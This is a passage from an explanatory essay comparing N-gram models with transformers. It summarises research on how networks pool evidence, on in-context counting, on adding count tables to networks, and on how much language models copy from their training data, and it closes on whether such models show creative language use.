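Pereira's 16 word classes shared evidence more crudely. Vectors allow many degrees of similarity, and "dog" can be close to "puppy" in some respects and to "wolf" in others.

How much to share depends on how much evidence there is. Kapatsinski (2026), in *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, describes an ideal learner that borrows from similar contexts when a context is rare and relies on the context's own record when it is common. One simple formula for this is

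estimate = (n × own frequency + k × frequency in similar contexts) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of times the context has occurred, and k increases with the similarity of the contexts. In the three-sentence corpus, "cat" occurs twice and is never followed by "slept", while "dog" is followed by "slept" half the time. With k set to 2, the estimate for "slept" after "cat" is (0 + 1) / 4, or 0.25. If "cat" had occurred 200 times without "slept", the estimate would be about 0.005. Backoff and interpolation also borrow evidence, but from shorter versions of the same context, not from similar words. Kapatsinski found that transformers borrow in roughly the ideal way, and borrow less as training goes on.

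### When sharing makes predictions worse

Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, proved that for any N-gram model there is a transformer that gives every string the same probability as that model does. Their construction uses one layer with N−1 attention heads, which are parts of the network that bring in information from earlier positions. Each head picks out one of the last N−1 words. The proof uses idealised attention that can give all other positions zero weight, whereas ordinary transformers give every position at least a little.

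But a transformer that could represent an N-gram table may not learn it from examples. Svete, Borenstein and colleagues tested this in *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024), using two kinds of random N-gram sources. In one kind, each context's probabilities were unrelated to those of any other context. In the other, the probabilities came from vectors, so similar contexts had similar continuations. Each model trained on 50,000 strings from a source. The table shows how far each model's probabilities were from the true ones, measured by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

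| Source | Best counting method | Network with a fixed window | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary, 8 symbols, N = 6 | 3.0 | 60.9 | 67.1 |
| Arbitrary, 16 symbols, N = 6 | 50.4 | 90.0 | 86.4 |
| Shared, 16 symbols, N = 6 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Shared, 256 symbols, N = 8 | 67.6 | 9.1 | 16.9 |

When contexts have nothing in common, what a network learns from one misleads it about another, and counting does much better. With 8 symbols there are only 32,768 five-symbol contexts, few enough for the counts to be reliable. With 256 symbols and N = 8 there are about 70 quadrillion contexts, so almost every context in new text is missing from the table of counts. Counting does badly there, while both networks can still use what they learned from similar contexts.

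The network with a fixed window did best on both shared sources. Its input is the same N−1 symbols that an N-gram table uses, so its advantage over counting can't come from a longer context. Real languages lie somewhere between the two kinds of source. Most nouns behave much like other nouns, but similar words can't be used to predict that "Francisco" usually follows "San".

### How far N-gram rules can imitate a transformer

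Most of a network's predictions might still amount to looking up counts. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) tested how often simple counting rules could reproduce a transformer's choice of next token.

Each rule takes up to seven tokens of context and does one of three things with each of them: keep it, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard that matches any token. For the context "the tired dog", three of the possible estimates for "slept" are

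count(the tired dog slept) / count(the tired dog)

count(the dog slept) / count(the dog)

count(the * dog slept) / count(the * dog)

The first rule is an ordinary 4-gram estimate. The second ignores "tired". The third uses a wildcard, written as a star, to pool every three-word context that begins with "the" and ends with "dog". There are 378 distinct rules in total.

Nguyen trained one transformer on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and a larger one on Wikipedia. For every token in held-out text, Nguyen picked the N-gram rule whose probabilities came closest to the transformer's, then checked whether the rule and the transformer had the same top prediction.

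| Rules available | Agreement on stories | Agreement on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Always the longest context found in the training text | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Best ordinary N-gram, of any length | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| The same, but also allowing dropped tokens | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| All 378 rules | 78.9% | 67.7% |

The transformer predicted the actual next token in the stories only about 70 percent of the time, so the rules often also matched its mistakes. For example, after "Roxy loved to", both the transformer and the closest rule predicted "play", but the story continued with "climb".

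These figures are easy to overinterpret because each rule was chosen using the transformer's own prediction. Nguyen points out that a set with one rule per vocabulary token, each always predicting its own token, would agree with any model 100 percent of the time and explain nothing. The 378 rules did better than that, because they also came closer to the transformer's full probability distribution when they could use more context. On the stories, the average distance fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Even with seven tokens, more than a quarter of the probability was on different tokens on average.

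The results show that some short pattern in the training text usually predicts the transformer's top next token, but not that the transformer uses that pattern or how it would choose among the rules. Nguyen therefore calls the rules a description, not an explanation. A model made of the rules alone would have to pick one without access to the transformer's prediction, and the one fixed rule in the table agreed with the transformer far less often.

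The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which was already small in 2024. Nguyen expected the rules to fall short for more capable models, which can, for instance, write a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics on request.

### From frequent words to longer sequences

Neural models' resemblance to N-gram models changes during training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) studied 1,418 snapshots of models taken during training. Most were transformers, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The others were Mamba and RWKV models, which pass information forward from word to word instead of using attention. The study compared each snapshot's probabilities for words in new sentences with N-gram probabilities from the training text.

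Every model's predictions first came to resemble word frequencies, then bigram probabilities, then trigram probabilities, and so on up to 5-grams, the longest the study used. As the match with longer N-grams improved, the match with shorter ones got worse, especially in the larger models.

Michaelov and colleagues then tried to predict the models' log-probabilities from the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. At the early peak, these explained between 86 and 98 percent of the variation, depending on the model. The share then fell but stayed above half, even in the largest models. The models also kept assigning common words a higher probability than their 5-gram counts justified.

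"Francisco" is easy to predict after "San", so any good predictor will agree with the N-gram counts there, however it works. The three quantities could therefore explain half of the variation in a network's behaviour even if counting is less than half of what it does. The third quantity, similarity of meaning, isn't in an N-gram table. The larger models also started to do better on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning during the last phase, when the three quantities explained less of their behaviour.

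### Broad categories before narrow ones

Michaelov and colleagues suggest that models may have to go through a stage of N-gram prediction before they learn more abstract patterns. An experiment with an artificial language seems to show the opposite order. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained 100 tiny transformers on strings of words from four categories of 40 words each, M, N, P and Q, always in that order. P and Q were divided into smaller groups, and a word from one group of P could be followed only by the ten words in the matching group of Q.

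The transformers learned the broadest categories first. At 15,000 training steps, one model's 40 most probable words after a P word were exactly the 40 Q words, but the groups within Q were mixed together, with some words that never followed that P word in training ranked above words that did. In a separate run, the network had separated the main categories by step 24,000, their halves by step 69,000 and the smallest groups by step 134,000.

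A bigram table built from the same strings would never make the early mistake, because its count would be zero for every Q word outside the right group. So in this experiment the network began with something more general than the pair counts and had to learn the exceptions.

The two sets of results are compatible because Michaelov and colleagues measured how much context the predictions reflect, while Wang and colleagues measured how finely the network distinguishes between words. A network could at first learn only that nouns follow "the" and that some nouns are more common than others. Its predictions would already resemble a bigram table's, although it had learned nothing about "the dog" or "the cat" in particular. It could later learn finer distinctions and use longer contexts at the same time.

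Neither experiment settles which explanation is right for ordinary language. Michaelov and colleagues didn't test whether the early bigram-like predictions extended to suitable word pairs that were missing from the training text. In the artificial language, all words in a category were about equally common, so a stage based on word frequency could hardly show up. The networks also had only four numbers to represent each of 170 words, which left little room for remembering individual pairs.

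### When networks begin to remember exact strings

*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) followed up on the June experiment, which concerned categories, by testing memory for particular strings, which the earlier experiment hadn't done. The language had six categories of ten words each. Words from five of the categories always appeared in a fixed order, and a word from the sixth came either before or after them. The networks trained on only some of the permitted combinations.

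A network that has learned nothing needs 6 × log₂ 60, or 35.4 bits, to encode a string of six words. One that has learned the categories and their order perfectly, but not which strings were in the training set, needs 1 + 6 × log₂ 10, or 20.9 bits. Any further reduction for a training string must come from memorizing that string.

At first, the loss on training strings and the loss on unseen strings both fell towards 20.9 bits. In the smallest network, they stayed there. In the largest, the loss on training strings later dropped below that level, while the loss on unseen strings rose above it. By the end, the largest network assigned nearly every training string a higher probability than nearly every unseen one. This took 128 passes through the training set, over a million steps of 128 strings each.

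The networks treated seen and unseen strings alike, but this doesn't by itself prove that they had formed categories. A bigram table would also have accepted the unseen strings, because practically every permitted pair of neighbouring words occurred many times in the 50,000 different training combinations.

Another experiment in the same paper is harder to explain by counts. In a second artificial language, M words were always followed by N words, and P words by Q words. Wang and colleagues computed the average vector of the M words and that of the P words, then fed the network artificial vectors that lay on the line between the two averages and belonged to no real word. The network's predictions shifted smoothly from N words near the M end to Q words near the P end. A table of counts has no row for a word that doesn't exist, so it can't produce these predictions by lookup. In the largest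 network, the smooth pattern broke down after very long training, as the network increasingly memorised individual strings.

### Counting within the prompt

The counts in an N-gram table are fixed once it is built. Transformers can also pick up patterns from the text in their prompt, without any change to their weights. Some do this by computing N-gram statistics from that text.

*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on prompts that each contained 10 to 20 strings from a randomly generated finite-state machine. Every prompt, including the test prompts, used a different machine, so the network had to work out each new language from its strings rather than recall it from training.

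The researchers examined the attention heads of a network with eight layers. Heads in the second and third layers attended to the previous symbol, so that each position came to carry information about the two symbols before it. A head in the fifth layer then used this information to find earlier places in the prompt where the last two symbols had occurred, and attended to whatever came next. If the prompt contains A B C and now ends in A B, the head attends to C. Averaging over all such places gives

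count(A B C) / count(A B)

This is the trigram estimate, with the prompt as its corpus.

The predictions also resembled those of an N-gram model. Akyürek and colleagues compared a 12-layer transformer with several alternatives, again measuring distance on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Compared with | Distance from the transformer |
|---|---|
| Small network given only N-gram frequencies from the prompt | 0.16 |
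| Trigram model of the prompt | 0.21 |
| Finite-state machine fitted to the prompt by expectation-maximisation | 0.31 |
| The true source | 0.36 |

The transformer's predictions were thus closer to a trigram model's than to the correct probabilities. With enough training, transformers still predicted the strings more accurately than the standard N-gram models. Judging by the first row, this may be because a network that learns how to combine frequencies for contexts of different lengths can do better than a fixed backoff rule.

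Akyürek and colleagues also built attention heads of this kind into several types of network and trained them on ordinary text. This lowered perplexity by up to 6.7 percent in models with 340 million parameters, so N-gram statistics from the prompt are useful for natural language too.

Whether a network learns to count in this way depends on its training data. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of bigram sources with ten symbols each. Early in training, the networks computed only the frequency of each symbol in the prompt. With few sources in the set, they later memorised the sources and used the prompt only to identify which one it came from. With many sources, they switched abruptly to counting pairs of symbols in the prompt, which also worked for sources outside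 the training set. With an intermediate number of sources, some networks first learned to count pairs and later switched to memorising the sources.

A network that counts pairs in any prompt has learned a procedure for building a bigram table. This procedure goes beyond the statistics of the training corpus because it also works on sequences that a table built from that corpus would not contain. But bigrams cover only adjacent words, so the network needs other methods to link distant ones.

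### Adding a table of counts to a network

In the COUNT experiments, giving large networks an N-gram table improved their text prediction as much as an estimated 46 to 89 percent more computing would have. This suggests that the networks had not already learned everything in the table.

The method starts with a table of contexts of up to six tokens from the training corpus. For each context, the table lists the most frequent next tokens and their stupid backoff scores. A transformer already has an output vector for every token, which it uses to calculate that token's probability. COUNT multiplies the output vectors of the listed tokens by their scores and adds them up:

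f = (1/J) × Σ Σ S(w | h) × B(w)

B(w) is the output vector of token w, and S(w | h) is its score after context h. The sums run over J contexts of different lengths and over the tokens listed for each. The network then receives f together with the usual vector for the current token.

Take the words "chased the" from the three-sentence corpus, and use only the continuations that actually occur. The two-word context lists "cat" with a score of 1. The one-word context "the" lists "dog" and "cat" with 0.4 each and "bird" with 0.2. Averaging the two gives

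f = 0.7 × B(cat) + 0.2 × B(dog) + 0.1 × B(bird)

The network thus starts with a hint about what usually comes next, in a form it already uses for its own predictions. Its later layers can follow, adjust or override the hint using the rest of the prompt. When Magnusson and colleagues instead mixed the same counts into the network's final probabilities, the gain was smaller.

The models had between 60 million and 1 billion parameters. The largest table, at 797 gigabytes, fits in a computer's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than the memory of the graphics processors that run the network. With the table, a 1-billion-parameter model trained at 93 to 98 percent of normal speed.

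An alternative is to learn N-gram vectors during training, along with the rest of the model. There are too many possible N-grams to give each its own vector, so a method called Over-Encoding uses a formula to assign them to a limited number of slots. Unrelated N-grams may share a slot, so the method uses several sets of slots with different assignments to reduce the damage. Because these vectors change throughout training, they normally have to stay in the expensive memory. For a given number of learned parameters, COUNT gave the lowest loss in most comparisons.

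The gain from COUNT has two possible explanations, and both may be true. The network may lack some of the information in the table, such as the exact continuations of many names and set phrases, because storing these in shared weights is inefficient. Or it may be able to compute the same predictions itself, but having the table lets it use its layers for something else. Either way, separate counts record particular sequences well, and shared representations are good at handling sequences that no table contains.

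The benefit was also smaller outside plain text prediction. The models were tested on 74 configurations covering science, code, mathematics and other subjects, and scored by the probability they assigned to the correct answers. Ordinary transformers needed only an estimated 6 to 56 percent more computing to match those with the table. The experiments stopped at 1 billion parameters, so they don't show how much a far larger network would gain.

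Because the table is separate from the network, people can change it without retraining. Magnusson and colleagues mixed in counts from mathematical, biomedical or legal text, with a weight of one quarter, and did not change the network. The correct answers to questions in all three fields became more probable on average, but the number of questions answered correctly improved less consistently. The table's rows remain readable lists of tokens and scores, so a person can look up the entries for a given context and correct them by hand.

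## Can an N-gram model produce sentences that were not in its corpus?

An N-gram model can write new sentences, although its table holds nothing but counts from old ones. With N = 2 and no smoothing, the model of the three-sentence corpus gives a probability of 0.04 to each of these strings:

- the dog chased the cat
- the dog chased the bird
- the dog chased the dog slept

The first sentence is in the corpus. The second is new and grammatical. The third is new but ungrammatical, and the model can't distinguish it from the other two.

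### The same three sentences with N = 2, 3 and 4

In the bigram model, five equally likely routes lead from each "the". They give three strings with one "the", six with two, twelve with three, and so on without end. A string with k "the"s has probability (1/5)ᵏ. The table lists every string with one or two "the"s and one longer string, with their probabilities under three models.

| String | In the corpus? | English? | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 |
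|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the dog slept | yes | yes | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| the dog chased the cat | yes | yes | 1/25 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| the cat saw the bird | yes | yes | 1/25 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| the dog chased the bird | no | yes | 1/25 | 0 | 0 |
| the cat saw the cat | no | yes | 1/25 | 0 | 0 |
| the cat saw the dog slept | no | barely | 1/25 | 0 | 0 |
| the dog chased the dog slept | no | no | 1/25 | 0 | 0 |
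| the cat | no | no | 1/5 | 1/6 | 0 |
| the bird | no | no | 1/5 | 0 | 0 |
| the dog chased the cat saw the bird | no | no | 1/125 | 1/6 | 0 |
| all other strings | no | mostly no | 19/125 | 0 | 0 |

"The cat saw the dog slept" passes only if "saw" means "saw that", and the same reading rescues a few of the longer strings.

Adding up the columns shows how often each model writes something new.

| | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 |
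|---|---|---|---|
| Strings the model allows | infinitely many | 5 | 3 |
| Chance of a corpus sentence | 28% | 67% | 100% |
| Chance of a new string | 72% | 33% | 0% |

Most of the strings the bigram model produces are not in the corpus, but only one in nine of these new strings is "the dog chased the bird" or "the cat saw the cat". The trigram model cannot produce either sentence, and the 4-gram model produces only sentences from the corpus.

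### Fluency and copying

Without smoothing, an N-gram model can produce new sentences only by recombining N-grams from its corpus, so any new run of words must be at least N + 1 words long.

The model can stop copying a corpus sentence only at a context with at least two different continuations. The 4-gram table has only two such contexts, both at the start of a sentence. An opening "the" can be followed by "dog" or "cat", and an opening "the dog" by "chased" or "slept". After that, each context has one continuation, so the model has to copy the rest of the sentence. In a larger corpus, more contexts recur and the model has more places to switch, but each increase in N removes some of them, so copied runs can be much longer than N words.

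Papadopoulos, Roy and Pachet measured how much N-gram models copy from their corpus in *Avoiding Plagiarism in Markov Sequence Generation* (2014), using a 32,719-word English translation of *Eugene Onegin*. They generated a few hundred sequences from models with different N and recorded the longest run of words in each that also occurred in the poem. The median was 2 words for the bigram model, 9 for N = 4, 45 for N = 5 and 78 for N = 6. At N = 6 the middle half of the values lay between 77 and 79, which suggests that most of these sequences were copied whole from the poem.

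Their samples also show that text with more copying reads better. The bigram model produced "the flower was passion and theirs was one who taught her handkerchief". With N = 4, a sample began "Love's frantic torments went on beating and racking with their strain and stress", which is much more readable, but the same sample contained 20 consecutive words of the poem. Trigram models come in between. Jurafsky and Martin print a sentence from a trigram model of Jane Austen's novels that begins "'You are uniformly charming!' cried he, with a smile of associating". Every few words are fine, but the sentence as a whole makes no sense.

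Researchers noticed in the 1950s that N-gram models copy from their corpus. In a 1956 passage that Kornai quotes, Chomsky remarked that the output of such models looks more like English as the context grows because longer sequences are likely to come straight from the sample. Papadopoulos and colleagues trace the observation to *An Experiment in Musical Composition* (1957), in which Brooks, Hopkins and colleagues generated tunes with such models.

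A program can be barred from copying long runs of its corpus, but if it picks one word at a time, it can get stuck. Papadopoulos and colleagues give an example using the letters of ABRACADABRA. Suppose the model uses letter pairs, and the output must not contain any four letters in a row from the original. Only R can follow B and only A can follow R, so a program that writes AB and keeps going will produce the banned sequence ABRA. AB can therefore come only near the end, as in RADADACAB. The researchers avoid getting stuck by building a finite-state machine that accepts exactly the sequences that use permitted transitions and contain no banned run. The machine grows only in proportion to the corpus, so the method is practical for whole books. It prevents long copies, but it doesn't make the joins between the pieces any more sensible.

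### New N-grams from smoothing

A smoothed model can also produce N-grams that the corpus lacks. When the Kneser–Ney version of the small bigram model generates a word after "cat", 46 percent of the time it picks one that never followed "cat" in the corpus. A quarter of these new pairs are "cat chased" or "cat slept". The others are "cat the", "cat dog", "cat cat" and "cat bird", because the smoothing does not depend on whether a pair makes sense.

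A model trained on a large corpus gives much less probability to unseen pairs, so it produces fewer bad pairs per word. But a long text has many words and can still contain bad pairs, and after each one the model continues from the second word as it would after any other pair ending in that word.

Without smoothing, a model that learns from its own output can only lose N-grams. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, analysed what happens when someone builds a model from a corpus, replaces some or all of the corpus with the model's output, and repeats the process. In the simplest case, a unigram model, a word with frequency p is missing from a batch of M new words with probability

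(1 − p)ᴹ

If a word makes up one in 100,000 of the corpus, the probability that it is missing from a batch of 120,000 words is about 0.30. The word's expected frequency stays the same from one round to the next, but if the batch replaces the whole corpus and the word is missing, it is lost permanently.

Riis ran ten rounds with a trigram model of Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, generating 120,000 tokens in each round. Rare three-word sequences disappeared first. The model then backed off to shorter contexts more often, which kept the text flowing but made it increasingly generic.

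### Measuring novelty on real text

Researchers measure N-gram novelty as the share of a text's N-grams that are missing from a reference corpus. They calculate it separately for each length because it rises from near zero for single words to near 100% for runs of 50 words. These are the values for two of the bigram model's strings, checked against the three-sentence corpus without start and end marks.

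| Length of run | the dog chased the bird | the dog chased the dog slept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 6 |
| 2 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
| 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 4 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| 5 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 |

The good sentence and the bad one have similar scores because the measure detects only copying. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) investigated whether the measure has any bearing on creativity by comparing it with people's judgements.

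*How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) was the first broad study of this question for neural models. The researchers tested three networks trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, and GPT-2, trained on 7.7 billion words of web text. Each network continued 1,000 passages of held-out text for about 1,000 words each. The researchers compared these continuations with the human text that followed each passage. They counted an N-gram as new only if it appeared neither in the training text nor earlier in the same passage.

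In the human Wikipedia text, 6 percent of the bigrams and 31 percent of the trigrams were new, compared with 2 to 3 percent and 17 to 22 percent in the networks' text. An unsmoothed trigram model built from the same corpus would produce no new bigrams or trigrams, so it could not have generated nearly a third of the three-word sequences that people used in new articles on the same kinds of subject.

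For runs of more than six words, the networks' text was more novel than the human text, but GPT-2 sometimes reproduced passages of over 1,000 words. McCoy and colleagues suspected that repetition in the training text caused this copying. For example, the Wikipedia corpus has 159 articles about different years of the Boat Race, an annual rowing contest. One 100-word sequence from these articles occurs 56 times in the corpus, and all three networks trained on Wikipedia reproduced it.

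The researchers also used automatic parsers to look for novelty in sentence structure. About 74 percent of the sentences generated by Transformer-XL, one of the networks, had an overall structure that no training sentence had, compared with 76 percent for the human text. The networks' text had a smaller share of new word pairings than the human text. For instance, 13 percent of the grammatical links between two words were new in the human text, compared with 7 to 8 percent in the networks' text.

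GPT-2 made up words, such as "Swissified" and "IKEA-ness", and 96 percent of its new words were well formed. An N-gram model of whole words can't make up words because its vocabulary is fixed. An N-gram model of letters can, as Shannon's letter triples did with "CRATICT", but it has no way to connect a new word to a meaning. GPT-2 often failed to make that connection too, and only 28 percent of its new acronyms matched the phrases they were supposed to stand for, compared with 81 percent in the human text.

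### Why two studies found opposite patterns

Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, repeated the comparison at a much larger scale. They used the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, and searched all 334 billion tokens of the models' training corpus, the Pile.

The held-out part of the Pile was a poor standard for human novelty. A quarter of its documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training part, and 2.4 percent appeared there in full. Merrill and colleagues therefore used human text from Reddit and scientific papers, all from after the Pile's collection date.

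| Study | Length of run | New in human text | New in model text |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues, Wikipedia | 2 words | 6% | 2–3% |
| McCoy and colleagues, Wikipedia | 3 words | 31% | 17–22% |
| Merrill and colleagues | 2 tokens | 5% | 8% |
| Merrill and colleagues | 10 tokens | 98% | 93% |
| Merrill and colleagues | 100 tokens | 100% | 99% |

Here the model's text was slightly more novel than human text in short runs of tokens and less novel in runs of more than four. This reverses the earlier result. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the larger models and corpus may be the reason, but other differences between the two studies could produce the reversal by themselves.

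The 2021 study sampled each word from the networks' 40 most probable options, which excluded the rare words that make new bigrams. Merrill and colleagues sampled from the full range of options by default, and found that restricting the choice made the text less novel. When they lowered the temperature from the usual 1 to 0.5, which gives the most probable options more weight, the share of new 10-token runs fell from 93 to 71 percent. Liu and colleagues found the same tendency with Llama 2. When they always took the model's most probable token, the resulting text matched longer runs of the Pile than human text did.

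Duplicates may similarly explain the long runs. The human text in the earlier study came from the same collections as the training text, so passages that appeared in both could have made people look less original than they were. In Merrill and colleagues' data, Pythia's text was more original than the duplicated held-out text at every length, but less original than the newer text on long runs.

Larger models copied more. For each token, Merrill and colleagues measured the length of the longest run of tokens ending there that also occurred in the Pile. The average rose from 4.2 tokens for the smallest Pythia model to 6.2 for the largest, and was 4.7 for the newer human text. Many of the longest copies were boilerplate, such as a software licence that occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile.

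### Professional writers, chatbots and web text

Another measure counts words instead of N-grams. In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) chose a minimum length L and calculated the share of a text's words that are not part of any run of L or more words found in the corpus. For example, the small corpus contains the run "the dog chased the", so with L = 3, only "bird" counts as unique in "the dog chased the bird", and the score is 1/5. They added up the scores for a range of lengths to get the Creativity Index.

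"AI as Humanity's Salieri" compared published novels, poems and famous speeches with texts by ChatGPT, Llama 2 and other models of the time, using an index of how much of a text's wording does not appear in a corpus of 900 million web documents. Human writing scored 52 percent higher than the models' for novels, 31 percent higher for poems and 115 percent higher for speeches. When the search also accepted close paraphrases, the gap for novels widened to 103 percent, so some of the models' new wording closely paraphrased existing text.

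Famous works are all over the web, so Lu and colleagues had to leave out any document that copied, quoted or cited the work they were testing. Without this step the human scores would have been meaningless, but it may also have removed some ordinary overlap, which would give the human writers an advantage. The human texts were also by professionals and historical figures, not average writers.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) got less consistent results with more ordinary writing. They asked models to finish children's stories, write single lines of poetry and solve practical problems with household objects, then searched the models' training data. The table shows the share of new 5-grams for two of the tasks.

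| Writer | Poetry | Practical problems |
|---|---|---|
| People | 36% | 60% |
| OLMo-7B, before instruction training | 41% | 52% |
| OLMo-7B, after instruction training | 71% | 56% |

Lu and colleagues found that training a model to follow instructions and please users lowered its index by 30 percent on average, whereas Padmakumar and colleagues found that it raised novelty. Padmakumar's group thinks the results differ because it searched each model's own training data, while Lu's group searched a general collection of web text. The evidence for this explanation comes from a single pair of models.

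They also found that raising the temperature steadily increased the share of new N-grams, but beyond some point the quality of the writing dropped, as judged by another language model, GPT-4o. Smoothed N-gram models have much the same tradeoff, because the easiest way to get new word sequences is to accept less probable ones.

Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, looked for longer copies by searching 10 terabytes of web text for strings of at least 50 characters from chatbots' answers to everyday requests. Between 7 and 15 percent of the chatbots' text, depending on the model, matched the web text in this way. Explanations and tutorials contained at least three times as much matching text as creative writing. On comparable tasks, more than half of the human texts contained no such match. Human film reviews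 had an unusually high average of over 7 percent because some reviewers had plagiarised.

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse order. People and models continued the same openings of essays, stories, news articles and other texts, and the human versions shared the longest runs with a corpus of text from before 2023. Models without instruction training shared shorter runs, and models with it shared the shortest. The difference was largest where the corpus and the human texts came from closely related sources. This makes the human result hard to compare with those of Merrill and Aerni, who both used human text written after their corpus. The comparison between the two kinds of model is more reliable because both started from the same openings. It is consistent with Padmakumar and colleagues'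 finding that instruction training can move text away from existing wording.

In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) ran a newer search on a much larger model, OLMo 3 32B, and its complete pre-training corpus of about 6 trillion tokens. They prompted it and two smaller models with ordinary sentences that were not in the training data, and let them write up to 256 tokens. The longest copied run in each text averaged 13 to 18 tokens, depending on the model and the type of sentence. At most 3 in 10,000 outputs were complete copies of 50 tokens or more.

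## How does this differ from the creativity of people using a language?

People using a language also produce new sentences all the time, mostly without any special talent. Chomsky calls this the creative aspect of language use, and it has little to do with art. *The Creative Aspect of Language Use and the Implications for Linguistic Science* (Asoulin, 2013) traces the idea to the seventeenth-century philosopher René Descartes, who thought that ordinary speech sets people apart from animals and machines more clearly than anything else.

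On this account, ordinary speech has three marks:

- Its range is unbounded, so people can produce and understand any number of sentences that are new to them.
- It is free from control by the situation, because neither the speaker's surroundings nor their bodily state fixes what they say.
- It is nevertheless appropriate to the situation, and other people recognise it as such.

Ordinary speech combines all three marks, though each is easy to achieve without the others. For example, a program that prints random letters has an unbounded range, and a doorbell responds appropriately when someone presses it.

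### An unbounded range

An N-gram model can have an unbounded range. The bigram model of the three-sentence corpus has one because its table loops from "the" to "dog" to "chased" and back to "the".

Loops can even imitate some of the recursion that linguists describe. Asoulin repeats an example in which one place sits inside another, "the hole in the tree in the glade by the stream." The phrase can be extended without limit, and a bigram model with the right word pairs could also keep extending it, since each new piece attaches to the end. But the model's table doesn't record which place contains which, so it could just as easily produce "the glade in the hole."

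Descartes also meant more by the first mark, an unbounded expression of thought, than an endless list of strings. He meant that people can find words for nearly anything that occurs to them. The small bigram model can produce infinitely many strings, but they use only seven different words and are all about a dog, a cat and a bird.

### Freedom and randomness

To illustrate freedom from control, Asoulin imagines someone who talks about elephants when there are none around, and someone who is surrounded by elephants but talks about a book of poems by Federico García Lorca. The surroundings don't explain what either person chooses to talk about.

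By that standard alone, an N-gram model looks free. It has no access to its surroundings, so they can't affect what it writes. When it samples, the previous words alone don't determine the next one, but the table and a series of random numbers do. The numbers 0.13, 0.31 and 0.92 produced "the dog chased the bird", and they will produce it every time. Without random numbers, the model's output has no variety. A program that always took the first of the most probable words in each row would repeat "the dog chased" forever.

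Chomsky describes ordinary speech as "guided but not determined" by the speaker's internal state and circumstances. Someone who brings up elephants could have brought up something else, and other people can usually see a point in the choice. An n-gram model may produce "bird" instead of "cat" because of a random number, but that number has no connection with any purpose the sentence could serve.

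Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, discuss a similar case from Berys Gaut, in which someone accidentally knocks over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and form a beautiful, original picture. Gaut says this person was not creative, and he and many others conclude that creativity requires a conscious intention.

Pearson and colleagues reject the philosophers' requirement that creativity involve intention. One of their reasons is that experts and journalists increasingly call AI systems creative, even though the philosophers think such systems have no intentions. Some of their evidence is an N-gram count showing that the bigram "creative AI" became much more common in Google's collection of books from about 2017. They concede that the count includes writers who deny that AI can be creative, because it covers only those two words and not the rest of the sentence.

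They themselves propose that creativity is an ability. When we call someone creative, we infer that they are organised in a way that would produce new, valuable and surprising things in other circumstances too. This would exclude the paint spill without mentioning intention, because most spills just make a mess. The small bigram model also fails this test, because only one in nine of its new strings is a sensible sentence.

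Creativity may still require some unpredictability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), Gaut and Maria Kronfeldner argue that people can't foresee exactly what they will create, since otherwise they would already have created it. So randomness doesn't rule out creativity, but something has to select among the results.

The second mark has its own weakness, because human speech may have causes too. Someone who brings up elephants may have watched a film about them the night before. Asoulin denies only that a scientific theory of language can usefully include such causes, not that they exist. If speech does have causes, the speaker and the model differ mainly in what those causes are. A speaker's include memories, aims and the other person's reactions, while the model's are word counts and a random number.

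### Fitting the situation

The third mark is where N-gram models fail most clearly. Suppose a 4-gram model has to reply to one of these messages:

- Congratulations on the baby! How are you?
- I just heard about the accident. How are you?

If we ignore punctuation, the model's three words of context are "how are you" in both cases, so it gives every possible reply the same probability after either message. By the fourth word of the reply, even the question has dropped out of the context. A larger N would bring "baby" or "accident" into the context, but few corpora contain many examples of such long sequences, so the model would usually back off to a shorter context. Large language models process the whole message and can easily distinguish the two.

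Whether a reply is appropriate depends largely on things beyond the earlier words, such as who is asking, how well the two people know each other, and whether the question is more than a greeting. A person can draw on all of this, but an N-gram model works in a closed input setting, so it has only its corpus and the last N−1 words.

An n-gram model's output may still fit the situation by luck, or because readers interpret it in a way that fits. Asoulin points out that people assume what others say is relevant and look for an interpretation that makes it so. One apt reply is therefore weak evidence that a model can respond appropriately. Asoulin also doubts that any theory could list the circumstances in which a given sentence is appropriate, because everyday speech is full of ambiguity, allusion and metaphor. In practice, researchers have to ask people what they find appropriate.

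An N-gram model can be part of a larger system whose output fits the situation, such as a speech recogniser. In that case, the speaker decides what to say, not the model.

### New words and new subjects

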